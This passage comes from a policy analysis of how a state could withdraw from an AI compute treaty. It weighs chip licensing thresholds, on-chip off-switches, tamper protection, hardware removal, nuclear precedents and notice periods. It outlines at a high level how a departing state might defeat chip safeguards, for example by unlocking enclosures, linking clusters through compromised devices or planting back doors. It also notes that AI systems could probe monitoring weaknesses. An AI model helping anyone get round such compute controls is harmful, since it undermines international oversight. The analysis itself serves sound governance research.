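Aarne and Petrie's third remedy is the guarantee processor, which holds a government's private key and numbers every file it signs. After signing version 2, the processor would not sign an extension of version 1 for the same period. If the published files were numbered 41 and 43, other states could ask to see number 42.

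A government needs backup copies of its key in case it loses one, but two signing devices with the same key could each sign a different file as number 42. Petrie and Aarne expect that proving a state did *not* sign something would take evidence from every device that holds its key. Even in an honest opt-out, if two of the states that signed version 2 also extend version 1 for E, they are doing what the signing device should prevent. The device would have to allow extensions that name E and refuse unlabeled ones.

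A public log would distinguish the open extension from the secret one. In *CHAINIAC*, a group of servers called witnesses jointly signs each new entry in a log of releases, and a user's device accepts only releases with that joint signature. If AI chips worked this way, a chip in a secret data center would reject an extension that had never appeared in the log, even if it were offline.

The witnesses could cheat too. To tolerate f dishonest witnesses, Nikitin and colleagues require at least 3f + 1 in total, so seven witnesses can tolerate two. If each entry needs five signatures, any two groups of five signers share at least three witnesses. At least one of those three is honest and would refuse to sign two conflicting entries. With one witness for each of the five states, the log could tolerate only one dishonest witness. If E had left and was willing to cheat, the other four would all have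 to be honest until they replaced its witness.

Nikitin and colleagues built a prototype and tested it on packages from Debian, a free operating system. With more than a hundred verifiers, each verifier took about five minutes on average to approve a package, and most of that time went to rebuilding the software. That much time would be trivial for a ruleset that changes every few months, but nobody is known to have adapted the system to AI chips.

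### Licenses from any state or from all of them

A chip needs a valid license to run, so the number of signatures a license requires determines who can turn the chip off. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a license could be valid with the signature of any one of several major states, in which case a chip would be disabled only if all of them refused to sign. If the license instead required all of their signatures, any one state could disable the chip by refusing.

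Both arrangements cause problems when a state leaves. Under the first, E can keep licensing its own chips as long as the chips list its key. It could also license smuggled chips, or those of a laboratory in A that A's government had cut off. The chips would still enforce the ruleset installed on them. But if the treaty relies on a minimum version number in each license to force updates, E could issue licenses that allow version 1.

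Under the second arrangement, E could shut down AI computing in the other four countries by refusing to sign. Those countries could remove E's key only if the rules for signing updates let them do so without E's signature, and they would have to finish before their licenses ran out.

An intermediate threshold avoids both extremes. Petrie's 2024 licensing design uses two-thirds as an example, mainly to limit the damage if someone steals a regulator's key. With five states, two-thirds rounds up to four, so after E leaves, every license would need signatures from all four remaining members. With a threshold of three, the members could still issue licenses after losing another signer, and E would need two of them to sign before it could license its own chips.

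### Thousands of checks inside one chip

The strongest published design for withholding permission is the embedded off-switch that Petrie proposed in 2025. It uses thousands of circuits, called security blocks, that each require a fresh license. An attacker would have to disable most of these blocks without damaging the logic beside them, whereas a guarantee processor is a single target.

A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100. The main version checks signatures with a public key, so the chip contains no secret worth stealing. Petrie proposes mixing in other kinds of block in case someone breaks the cryptography. One kind uses no cryptography and instead shares 10,000 secret bits with the licensing authority. Each license must reveal 50 of these bits, which the block chooses at random. After about 100 licenses over five years, an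 eavesdropper would know at most half of the bits. Guessing the missing part of a new license would then take about a year at one attempt a second.

This would make leaving much more abrupt for E. E could not save up licenses before withdrawing, because each one answers a challenge that the chip has only just produced. Holding back firmware updates would not help, since the blocks do not depend on the firmware. If licenses lasted only days, E's chips would stop within days of the first refusal.

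The design would also make E's departure harder on the states that stay. The public keys are part of the circuit, so no update can add or remove one. If each block required signatures from four of five states, E's departure would mean that all four remaining states had to sign every license for the rest of the chip's life. A second departure would permanently disable every such chip unless one of the departed states agreed to sign. In general, a system that requires signatures from k of n fixed keys can lose at most n − k signers and still work.

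The states could avoid this by building a single public key into the chips and splitting the matching private key into shares, so that any four of the five holders can sign together. After E left, the others could create new shares for four holders without changing the chips. But the old shares would still work, so enough of the remaining members would have to destroy theirs to prevent anyone from combining them with E's to sign.

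An off-switch also cannot enforce a cap on training runs, because it can only let a chip work or stop it. Petrie suggests that later versions could issue licenses for particular models or approved workloads. Until then, the states would need a ruleset as well as the off-switch.

It is uncertain whether the blocks would stop a determined government. The main adversary Petrie considers is a secret private project with about $1 billion that wants to unlock more than 10,000 chips. Petrie treats a state that openly attacks chips in its possession as a more ambitious case, and a state that has left the treaty would fall into that category.

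Petrie's paper reports no prototype. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classes off-switches as technically plausible but lacking a working prototype. It rates shared cryptographic control of training runs lower, as speculative, and says that nobody has settled how to manage the keys or what should happen when a signatory does not respond. Even so, four of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include kill switches.

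A simpler switch is further along in development. Forzani (2026), in *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, implemented one in the code engineers use to describe a chip's circuits and verified it on two GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. The module takes up less than a millionth of a GPU's area and authenticates a command in about 1,376 clock cycles, which is under a microsecond at the speed of a current AI chip. It disables or slows the GPU when it receives a valid message, whereas Petrie's blocks act when no license arrives. It also relies on one module and a secret key stored on the chip. Forzani's result makes it likely that authentication on the chip would take little area and time, but nobody has publicly tested thousands of independent blocks against a well-equipped attacker.

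## What happens to the hardware after withdrawal

Signing keys and licenses control E's chips only while the guarantee processors work as designed. The chips are in E's data centers, and once E has withdrawn, the treaty no longer gives foreign inspectors the right to enter. E's engineers can then openly try to defeat the processors, with their government's support and no deadline.

### When the inspectors leave

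While E is a member, it can tamper with chips only in secret. Aarne and Petrie do not expect the first enclosures to withstand someone with unrestricted access, so they propose a registry of all devices, random visits to check that the enclosures are intact, and cameras on installed clusters. Devices would also log when they were switched off, and owners would have to explain the gaps.

Even light inspection makes large-scale tampering risky. If inspectors examine a random share p of all devices, the chance that they pick at least one of n altered devices is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Aarne and Petrie apply this formula to factory tests. If testers examine one device in 1,000, they have a 63% chance of picking at least one from a compromised batch of 1,000. If E altered 5,000 chips in its data centers, inspectors working at the same rate would have a 99% chance of picking at least one, but after withdrawal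 the inspection rate falls to zero.

Withdrawal is a problem for the security standard that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recommends. The paper argues that the devices do not have to be tamper-proof, provided that a state attacking its own chips leaves evidence for inspectors to find. This is modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear facilities. Once E has openly left the agreement, the prospect of leaving evidence will hardly deter it from tampering.

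The remaining protection is the enclosure's ability to wipe its keys or destroy the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* predicts that a state with specialized laboratories could defeat individual chips, but repeating the work on thousands of them would be economically implausible. The strength of this protection therefore depends heavily on how long each chip takes to unlock. If E had 100 teams and each needed a day per chip, unlocking 100,000 chips would take 1,000 days. At an hour per chip, working around the clock, it would take about six weeks. A firmware flaw could be worse, because E might exploit it on every chip at once.

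E may not need to unlock all its chips. Aarne and Petrie note that one compromised device may be enough to extract a powerful model, so the other states should stop sharing encrypted models with E's devices before E leaves. If a baseline ruleset limited E's 100,000 chips to isolated clusters of 16, E could link the clusters through compromised devices of the kind O'Gara and colleagues warn about. With one in each cluster, E would have to break 6,250 devices instead of 100,000.

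A state planning to leave could also prepare while still a member. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a back door added during design or manufacture as a more serious threat than attacks on single chips, because it would affect a whole production run. Aarne and Petrie's safeguards include having a party other than the manufacturer test the guarantee processors, and imaging a random sample of finished devices in detail.

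### How long stronger protection would take

Today's commercial security features are generally not designed to stop a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip, according to CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024). It estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop adequate hardware security, including tamper-evident and tamper-proof designs. For defenses against a state that attacks covertly and fears being caught, the full report estimates that an ideal solution would take two to five years to develop, while weaker ones that might still be workable would take only months.

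*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gave similar figures in June 2025, with one to five years for tamper-evident chips and two to five for flexHEG devices. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds about four years to CNAS's figure of 18 months to four years, because protected chips would also have to come into wide use. The total is five and a half to eight years.

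These are forecasts of engineering time, and no public test shows that the finished enclosures would survive an open attack by a state. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also warns that the methods it describes for monitoring chip use would probably not withstand highly capable AI systems. A departing state could use whatever AI it still had to look for weaknesses.

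Aarne and Petrie suggest having rival blocs build each other's enclosures. A and its allies would make the enclosures for E's chips, and E would make the ones for theirs, so each side would have a strong motive to make them hard to break. E might fear a hidden back door, but its rivals could exploit one only if they could reach the chips. Aarne and Petrie would not use this method for the guarantee processor, because a hidden flaw in its licensing function might let one bloc restrict the other's chips.

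### Removing the hardware before the exit

If E could eventually break into any enclosure, the other states could insist that the hardware leave E's territory before E withdraws. Article XV takes this approach in the 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research organization concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. A state may withdraw under the usual extraordinary-events clause after giving 12 months' notice. During those months, it must help the other members certify that it will be unable to develop or run dangerous AI systems after it leaves.

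A state that withdraws must give up its advanced chip-making equipment and every cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s. Under supervision, it must either move this hardware to a place approved by the agreement's Executive Council or make it permanently inoperable. H100s usually come eight to a server, so even a university laboratory with a cluster of three servers would lose it.

Because E would have to hand over its chips while it was still a member, the duty would not need to survive the exit under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention. The handover would also be easier to organize than under most other proposals. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only the draft by Scher and colleagues requires members to gather their chips in monitored facilities, so inspectors would already know where most of the chips were.

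E could still have its trained models after its chips are removed, because models are files that it could copy and later run on rented or smuggled hardware. Article XV also depends on E's cooperation for a full year, and a government that thinks its supreme interests are at stake may refuse. The draft addresses this through Article XII, which permits "protective actions" against both members and non-members.

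These actions include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips, and military strikes on AI hardware. A state needs credible evidence that the target is developing artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks) or is about to start. Its response must be necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, it must first try other measures, such as sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not annex or permanently occupy territory.

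Members promise not to retaliate against measured protective actions, but E would no longer be bound by that promise. The draft relies on the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the UN Charter and says self-defense may require acting pre-emptively. Article 51 refers to an armed attack, and many international lawyers would not consider a training run to be one. If E had nuclear weapons, a strike on its data centers could start a much larger war.

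Scher and colleagues cite Iran as a precedent. Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, while Iran was still a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the United States joined nine days later. The strikes damaged Iran's enrichment plants, but Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and by November the agency could no longer verify where Iran's highly enriched uranium was. Chips are easier to move than enrichment plants, so an attack that ended inspections might leave E with chips that nobody was tracking.

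Scher and colleagues acknowledge that barriers to withdrawal are hard to create in practice, and that Article XV goes beyond what they readily found in past treaties. One of the draft's authors has since said that they have little confidence in the particular withdrawal terms and expect a lot of negotiation over them.

Critics doubt that governments would sign such an agreement. One objection is that if China proposed it, the United States could see the proposal as an attempt to slow it down. Another is that neither country's leader could persuade the politicians and business leaders who support them to give up so much power permanently. The author replied that the draft assumes leaders who are already very worried about superintelligence. A country that stayed outside would then either get no AI chips or risk having other states disrupt its AI projects.

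That reply is more convincing for a country that imports its chips than for the United States or China. If either of them withdrew, it would have to let its main rival supervise the removal of its AI industry.

### Kill switches and data centers abroad

The notes to Article XV mention three stronger options that Scher and colleagues left out of the text. One is licensing by several states, which can stop E's chips from running, but E keeps the chips.

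Another option is a mutual kill switch. US and Chinese officials would install switches in each other's clusters, and either side could permanently shut down the other's chips. After an exit, the departing state could block the signal or remove the switch, so the other side would have to use it before the exit took effect, perhaps on the day it received the notice. This would destroy chips that the departing state was still entitled to use and give each side a reason to act first in a crisis. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the IAEA, often cited as a model for AI, works with the consent of its members and cannot switch off a nuclear plant remotely.

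The last option is to put important data centers in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy the chips if E withdrew. E's companies would use the chips over the internet, and its engineers would never have physical access to them. This is the only one of the three options that doesn't depend on a device surviving in the departing state's possession.

Keeping the chips in a sixth state, F, would also make E dependent on F, which could cut off E's computing during an unrelated dispute or try to spy on what E was running. Few governments would place military or intelligence work there. F would also need a lot of electricity, since 100,000 H100s draw roughly 100 megawatts. If F left the agreement, it would have everyone's chips. The members could reduce that risk by using several hosts, with none holding enough chips for a large training run.

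### What nuclear suppliers can demand

No AI treaty exists yet, so the closest precedent for withdrawal is nuclear trade, in which exporters have tried for decades to keep some control over reactors and fuel after delivery.

Most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept IAEA safeguards, the agency's system of inspections and accounting, on all their nuclear material. Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model agreement for these states, safeguards last only as long as the state remains a party to the treaty. If it leaves, inspectors lose their right of access under that agreement.

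Older agreements attach safeguards to particular items, such as an imported reactor. GOV/1621, an IAEA document from 1973, sets out the principle that these safeguards should continue for as long as the state uses the item and should also cover the nuclear material the item produces. The safeguards do not depend on membership in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An AI agreement could copy this by putting the duty to keep guarantee processors and admit inspectors into the contract for each shipment of chips as well as the treaty.

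Some suppliers also reserve the right to take back their exports. Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act requires this right in nuclear cooperation agreements. If the partner explodes a nuclear device or ends its IAEA safeguards agreement, the United States can demand the return of the supplied items and any weapons-usable material made with them. The law exempts agreements with the recognized nuclear-weapon states from this requirement. The United States and China would probably want a similar exemption in an AI agreement, although their withdrawal would matter most.

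Security Council Resolution 1887 (2009) encouraged all nuclear exporters to reserve the right to take back what they had supplied if the buyer withdrew from its safeguards agreement or violated it. It used the stronger word "urges" in asking exporters to require that safeguards continue on items already supplied. Both provisions are non-binding recommendations. The council also undertook to address any notice of withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty without delay, and affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving.

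Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have discussed going further at their review meetings. France proposed in 2004 that a departing state should stop using nuclear items it had acquired from other countries, and either return them or freeze or dismantle them under international verification. Iran and other states resisted such proposals, which they saw as rewriting the right to withdraw. The 2010 review conference's final document recorded only that numerous states accepted that suppliers could put return or dismantling clauses in their contracts. That passage was part of the conference president's summary, which the members had not agreed on. The 2015 and 2022 review conferences ended without an agreed final document.

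### What anyone recovered

No supplier is publicly known to have used a right of return to recover a reactor from an unwilling government. In 1974, India used plutonium from CIRUS, a research reactor Canada had supplied, in its first nuclear test. India had promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes and described the test as a peaceful explosion. Canada ended nuclear cooperation with India, but India kept the reactor and ran it until 2010.

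Safeguards have outlasted a supply agreement when the buyer still had something to gain. When the US agreement covering two reactors at Tarapur in India expired in 1993, India still needed imported fuel to run the reactors, and it made a new agreement with the IAEA that kept them under safeguards. AI chips give a supplier less leverage of this kind because they can run for years without new deliveries.

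The clearest case of physical removal came after Iraq's military defeat in 1991, when the Security Council ordered it to give up its weapons-usable nuclear material. By February 1994 the IAEA had shipped out the highly enriched uranium that France and the Soviet Union had supplied.

North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It gave the required three months' notice in March 1993, then suspended the withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, it froze its plutonium program, and IAEA inspectors monitored about 8,000 spent fuel rods. After the deal broke down in late 2002, North Korea removed the agency's seals and cameras and expelled the inspectors. On January 10, 2003, it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day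 of the notice period.

Because the seals and cameras were tamper-evident, the world knew within days that North Korea had disabled them. The IAEA's board referred the case to the Security Council in February 2003, but the council adopted no resolution on North Korea until July 2006, after a series of missile tests. In the meantime, North Korea extracted plutonium from the fuel rods. It tested a nuclear device in October 2006. Resolution 1718 then imposed sanctions and demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal. North Korea refused and carried out five more nuclear tests by 2017. Scher and colleagues cite the resolution as a precedent for acting against a state that has left a treaty, but acknowledge that the consequences did not stop North Korea.

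A right of return would have made little difference, because North Korea had itself built the reactor that produced the plutonium. The Soviet Union had supplied a smaller research reactor, which had its own safeguards agreement from 1977, but the IAEA could not enforce that agreement after the expulsion either. Under the 1994 deal, an international consortium had begun building two power reactors in North Korea. When its last workers left in January 2006, North Korea would not even let them take their vehicles and construction equipment.

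Chips are easier than reactors to ship home, but also easier to hide. A contract clause would therefore work best with a state that expects to buy more chips. If a state were prepared to do without more, the suppliers would be in much the same position as the consortium.

### Chips made before the agreement

Even perfect locks would not cover chips sold before the agreement. Aarne and Petrie suggest a census based on manufacturers' records, followed by a recall of some older chips to add guarantee processors to them. They expect high coverage, because most AI chips belong to a few large companies, but they doubt anyone could prove that no secret government data center exists.

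Koopmanschap and Barten show that public knowledge of who owns AI chips and where they are is incomplete. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips and has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China. The other 3.4 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, and the facilities Epoch AI has identified house only 15% of the total. Governments should be able to find many more because they can demand sales records and send inspectors.

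Even a gap of one chip in 200 could matter, because it would mean about 100,000 missing chips. If E had hidden that many, each as fast as an H100, it could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 12 days at peak speed. Satellites can reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, so E might spread the chips over many smaller sites, which would make a large training run slower and harder to organize.

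Better training methods would also make the hidden chips more useful over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. Their draft restricts AI research partly for this reason, but E's researchers would be free of those restrictions once E left.

### Chips from a state's own factories

A departing state with its own factories can also make new chips without guarantee processors. Signatures from other states cannot prevent this, and Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that no technical mechanism could.

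Few states could produce frontier AI chips today. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines for the most advanced form of chip lithography, which prints circuits onto silicon. Three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory could not currently produce frontier AI chips. But a state that has left the agreement doesn't have to keep its factory secret, so E's obstacle would be getting the machines, parts and materials.

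The other members could cut off that supply as long as they all cooperated. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expresses doubt that shared export controls can be made to hold up if a country later decides to break them. If the company that made E's machines was in B, the embargo would last only as long as B's government supported it.

China is the most important case, and experts disagree about how far behind it is in chipmaking. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites one assessment that China is generations behind in key areas such as advanced lithography, and another that its newest chips are approaching parity with recent Western designs. It also cites a formal model in which very strict export controls backfire by speeding up the rival's own chip industry. An embargo imposed after China withdraws from the agreement could have the same effect.

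Article XV is meant to prevent this by requiring the departing state to give up its chip-making equipment as well as its chips. It is the only measure in the draft and its notes, short of sanctions or force, that deals directly with future production. It would also be among the hardest for a major power to accept, because the same factories can make processors for phones, cars and weapons.

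## How much warning the other states get

The remaining members can prepare for most of this if they know early enough that E is leaving. They can remove E's key, stop sending encrypted models to its devices, cut off its supply of chipmaking machines and decide whether to keep their own cap. Most treaties allow time for such steps by requiring notice before a withdrawal takes effect.

### Notice periods in draft AI treaties

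Proposals for AI agreements differ widely on how much notice a state must give before it withdraws. Miotti proposes six months, twice the period in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and gives no reason for the figure. Scher and colleagues propose 12 months, so that the departing state has time to hand over its large clusters and chipmaking equipment under supervision. Finke recommends four months, based on the time it takes to build a data center.

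Finke imagines a state outside the treaty, previously far behind, that acquires enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a facility for them. The members should be able to leave the treaty in time to stay ahead of that state. The shortest build time planned for a gigawatt-scale data center is 12 months, but the fastest construction of any frontier facility so far took about four months.

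This reasoning makes four months a maximum. Finke wants to protect a departing member from an outsider, whereas Scher and colleagues want to protect everyone else from the departing member. A longer notice period better protects everyone else but leaves the departing member more exposed to the outsider. Finke's figure would fall if construction became faster or the treaty restricted smaller data centers. Finke also assumes that the members cannot reliably prevent or predict an outsider's growth in computing power. If they could, they would have less need for a quick exit.

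Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, citing the disputes over withdrawals from the Anti-Ballistic Missile and Non-Proliferation treaties and the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships. The naval treaty is weak support for omitting the clause, because any party could end it after its initial term by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty lapsed for everyone at the end of 1936. The other navies still had time to react, because a battleship took years to build. Japan began the *Yamato* in 1937 and commissioned it in December 1941. A state that already had its AI chips when it withdrew would not face that delay.

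Without a withdrawal clause, E would fall under the Vienna Convention's default rule and might have no right to leave. Finke's agreement would also expire after five years unless the members agreed on conditions for relaxing the limits or extended it by two years. Everyone would know the expiry date from the start, but Finke warns that developers who expected no extension could spend the remaining time preparing to expand.

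| Agreement | Notice required |
|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, Biological Weapons Convention, New START | 3 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days |
| Finke's recommendation | 4 months |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, START, Miotti's draft | 6 months |
| Outer Space Treaty, Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, draft by Scher and colleagues | 12 months |
| Paris Agreement | 12 months, and no notice during the first three years |
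| Washington Naval Treaty | 2 years, and no exit before the end of 1936 |

(Finke lists six months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its text requires three.)

Finke also compares the recommendation with the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau (2010) analyzed in *Exit, No Exit*. Four months is at the 28th percentile of those agreements' notice periods, so it is fairly short by general standards. The notice periods of six and 12 months in the two draft treaties rank higher, and the three months common in arms control ranks lower.

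Long notice is supposed to discourage sudden, opportunistic exits. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) cites Koremenos and Nau for this argument and adds that a right to leave insures a state against other members leaving first. Long notice also allows time for a country's politics to change. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, but the withdrawal could not take effect until November 4, 2020, the day after the presidential election. Trump lost the election, and the United States rejoined 107 days after leaving.

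### Commitments that warn when they lapse

A state can use a legal argument to shorten its notice period, as North Korea did in 2003. Petrie and colleagues describe a mechanism, called a binding commitment, that would make the chips themselves provide the warning.

An owner locks its own devices into a ruleset for a fixed term and cannot cancel the commitment early. The devices can prove to other states that the commitment exists. Each state commits on condition that the others do the same, and renews well before the current term ends. If E misses a renewal date, the others learn that it may be about to leave, and its chips keep enforcing the rules until the term ends.

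Suppose commitments last 12 months and each state renews every six months, restarting the 12 months each time. If E misses a renewal, the commitments on its chips still have six months to run, which gives the other states six months' warning. The warning equals the length of the term minus the time between renewals, so monthly renewals would increase it to 11 months. E would have to break into the devices to shorten this period, because a legal argument would not change it.

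The states also have to decide who commits first. Petrie and colleagues note that it is difficult to program a device to commit only if a rival's devices do. They suggest that the states take turns committing a subset of their devices. A might commit 5% of its chips, then E 5% of its own, and so on, so that neither side gets far ahead.

Because owners sign for their own devices, no foreign government can stop E's chips by withholding a signature. But the rules no longer bind the chips once the commitment ends. A long commitment also limits how E can respond if an outsider starts to catch up, and a flaw in the ruleset could last until the term ends unless the commitment allows corrections. A state might also miss a renewal by accident, so the treaty would need a procedure for explaining the delay.

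### A timeline for state E

Each ruleset the five states jointly sign lasts only 90 days, so a notice period spans several of them. Suppose the treaty requires six months' notice, E's chips run a ruleset signed on January 1, and E announces its withdrawal on March 1.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 1 | The current ruleset begins |
| March 1 | E gives notice |
| April 1 | The ruleset expires unless three states have signed an extension |
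| June 30 | The first extension expires, and E needs a second |
| September 1 | E's withdrawal takes effect |
| September 28 | The second extension expires |

If the extensions continue throughout the notice period, E's chips keep enforcing the treaty for 27 days after E leaves. The states could avoid this by signing a shorter second extension that ends on September 1. If the extensions stop in April, the ruleset expires five months before E's membership ends.

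| What the chips do on expiry | E keeps installing extensions | Extensions stop on April 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lock | They work under the cap until September 28, then stop | They stop while E is still a member |
| Baseline ruleset | They work under the cap until September 28, then only in small clusters or on approved workloads | The same limits apply from April 1 |
| Unlock | They are free of the cap 211 days after the notice | They are free of the cap 31 days after the notice |

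If the chips lock or fall back to a baseline, E cannot use them for a large training run on either schedule. The other states need the warning mainly because of chips outside the system and devices that E might break into.

If the chips unlock, E has a reason to stop installing extensions. Its operators would have uncapped chips on April 1, although the treaty would bind E until September. At peak speed, 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 operations by April 13 and one of 10^27 by July 26. E could also wait until March 31 to give notice, cutting the real warning to one day.

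Early renewal would also give the other states more warning. The treaty could require operators to install each extension at least 30 days before the old one expires. Attestations would then show by March 2 that E had missed the deadline. To get a full six months of warning this way, the states could give each ruleset a nine-month lifetime and renew it every three months. But E could then stay on an outdated ruleset for up to nine months.

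Licenses can stop E's chips before the ruleset expires. A chip that needs both a valid ruleset and a valid license stops when either one expires. If E receives its last 30-day license on August 31, that license would run until September 30, so the chips would stop when the ruleset expires on September 28. With three-day licenses, they would stop by September 3.

### How fast a rival could catch up

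Whether 31 days or six months is enough warning depends on the response window, which is the time other states have to act before a state that has stopped observing the agreement's limits gains a decisive lead. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates how this window changes during a pause in AI development. The model covers secret advances, not announced withdrawals, and its inputs are illustrative.

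Two countries agree to stop improving their AI systems but continue safety research. The follower is six months behind the leader. It makes progress through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of ideas from the leader. Diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and at first accounts for 81% of the follower's progress.

Suppose the follower secretly resumes work while the leader stays paused. Diffusion weakens as the gap closes, so the follower relies more and more on its own slower research. In a simplified version with constant research speed a, gap G and diffusion rate δ, catching up takes (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a) months. In the full model, a follower that resumes at the start of the pause takes 12 months to catch up, twice the original lag.

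The time a cheating follower needs to catch up with the leader shrinks as a pause goes on, even if both countries have complied until then, because they keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research capacity grows with the square root of computing power, so research capacity doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating a year into the pause needs 8.61 months to catch up. After two years it needs 5.74 months, although the gap between the two countries' AI systems has not changed. The response window is this catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own program.

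Gan then asks when both countries would prefer to cooperate. In the main example, each gets a payoff of 2.5 from mutual restraint, 3.2 from a secret advance that succeeds, 1.0 from an open race and 0.6 from waiting while the other advances. A country that discovers cheating in time restarts its program, because an open race is better for it than waiting, and both countries then get 1.0.

Monitoring produces an average of m findings per month, so the chance of catching a cheater within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). Cheating stops being attractive when m is at least 0.383/w, where 0.383 is the natural logarithm of (3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0). A shorter window therefore requires more monitoring.

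Each country also loses 27m from monitoring, and neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating instead of racing. That limits m to 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383/(1.5/27), or 6.89 months. With no delay in restarting, the follower's catch-up time falls below this minimum in month 18.9.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Can cooperation hold? |
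|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | No |

How long cooperation can last depends heavily on the inputs. If the leader needs two months to restart, cooperation can last only until month 10.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8, and doubling the cost makes cooperation impossible from the start. If both countries commit to the same safety research and verify it, cooperation can last until month 25.5.

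Rivals that are equally advanced have less time. A secret advance puts the cheater ahead at once, so Gan calculates how long it takes to build a decisive lead. Let Δ be the size of that lead, measured in months of full-speed progress from the start of the pause. Let d be the month in which the cheating begins, and γ the growth rate of research capacity, which is ln 2/12 a month. The window is:

(1/γ) × ln[1 + (e^(γΔ) − 1) × e^(−γd)]

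If a 12-month lead is decisive and a country starts cheating in month 24, the window is 3.86 months. In this case e^(γΔ) equals 2 and e^(−γd) equals 1/4, so the window is (12/ln 2) × ln 1.25. Cooperation between such rivals can last only until month 12.4.

The finding that the window steadily shrinks is more reliable than any of these dates, because Gan chose the payoffs without evidence about what governments value. Monitoring just strong enough to deter cheating would still catch only 32% of secret advances in time. The model also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is decisive. In the main example, a follower that cheated from the first day would overtake the leader, but the leader would still reach the model's final milestone first after restarting on schedule in month 36.

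The results also depend on the assumed risks. Gan's calibration comes from a scenario in which a race between the two countries has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, compared with 40% in the main example. With that scenario's risks, a leader that discovered cheating would at first prefer to keep waiting rather than join the race, so no amount of monitoring could deter the follower from cheating. Cooperation would be possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4, after safety research had made a race less dangerous.

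### An inference about fixed notice periods

Gan does not apply the model to treaty notice periods. The following inference from the model's numbers treats E as the follower and assumes that the treaty pauses frontier development while computing power keeps growing.

If E respects its notice period, growth in computing power does little harm, because the other states can prepare to resume development on the day E leaves. In Gan's model, a leader that restarts while still ahead keeps its lead if its research then advances at least as fast as the follower's own. Six months' notice is therefore enough at any point in the pause, as long as the others can restart in that time. Under a shared ruleset, they would first have to sign a version that lifts their own cap, and any one of them could block it until they have removed E's key.

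The danger is greater if E secretly starts work on the day it gives notice and the others wait for the notice period to end. At the beginning of the pause, E would need 12 months to catch up, so a six-month notice period would end six months before it did. From about month 23 of the pause, E would catch up in less than six months and overtake the others before its withdrawal took effect. If E and the others started level and a 12-month lead were decisive, E could gain that lead within the six-month notice period from about month 15. A 12-month notice period would give E enough time almost from the start of the pause. The treaty should therefore let the other members begin their response when they receive the notice.

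The other states may not want to resume development at all, since the treaty exists to prevent a race. They would then have until E caught up to persuade it to return or to put pressure on it. If E gave six months' notice at the start of the pause and respected it, E would begin work in month 6 and need another 10.25 months, which gives the others about 16 months. If E gave notice in month 18, they would have less than 12 months. E would then have to give almost a year's notice for them to have 16 months again.

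A treaty could lengthen the notice period on a fixed schedule as computing power grows, or the states could gradually lengthen their binding commitments. Either change would make it harder for a member to leave quickly if an outsider were catching up, and Finke supports a short notice period to allow that kind of exit.

Limiting how much computing power E could use outside the rules would avoid this conflict. Suppose E is six months behind the leader, learns nothing from it and has as many chips. By Gan's formula for this case, E would catch up in 1.2 months if it stopped following the rules in month 24. By the same formula, catching up would take 9.5 months if locks or a baseline ruleset left only 1% of that computing power available for frontier training.

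## Whether a way out makes the regime more or less credible

Other states may trust a government's promise less if it can withdraw from the agreement. But a government that can never leave may refuse to join, or may join and cheat. The effect of a way out on credibility therefore depends on what a state could gain by breaking with the agreement.

### When breaking the agreement pays

Aarne and Petrie model the choice as a game between two major states or blocs. Each can keep to an agreement on AI development or secretly break it. If one side discovers that the other has cheated, it drops the limits too, and the two race. The model uses four quantities:

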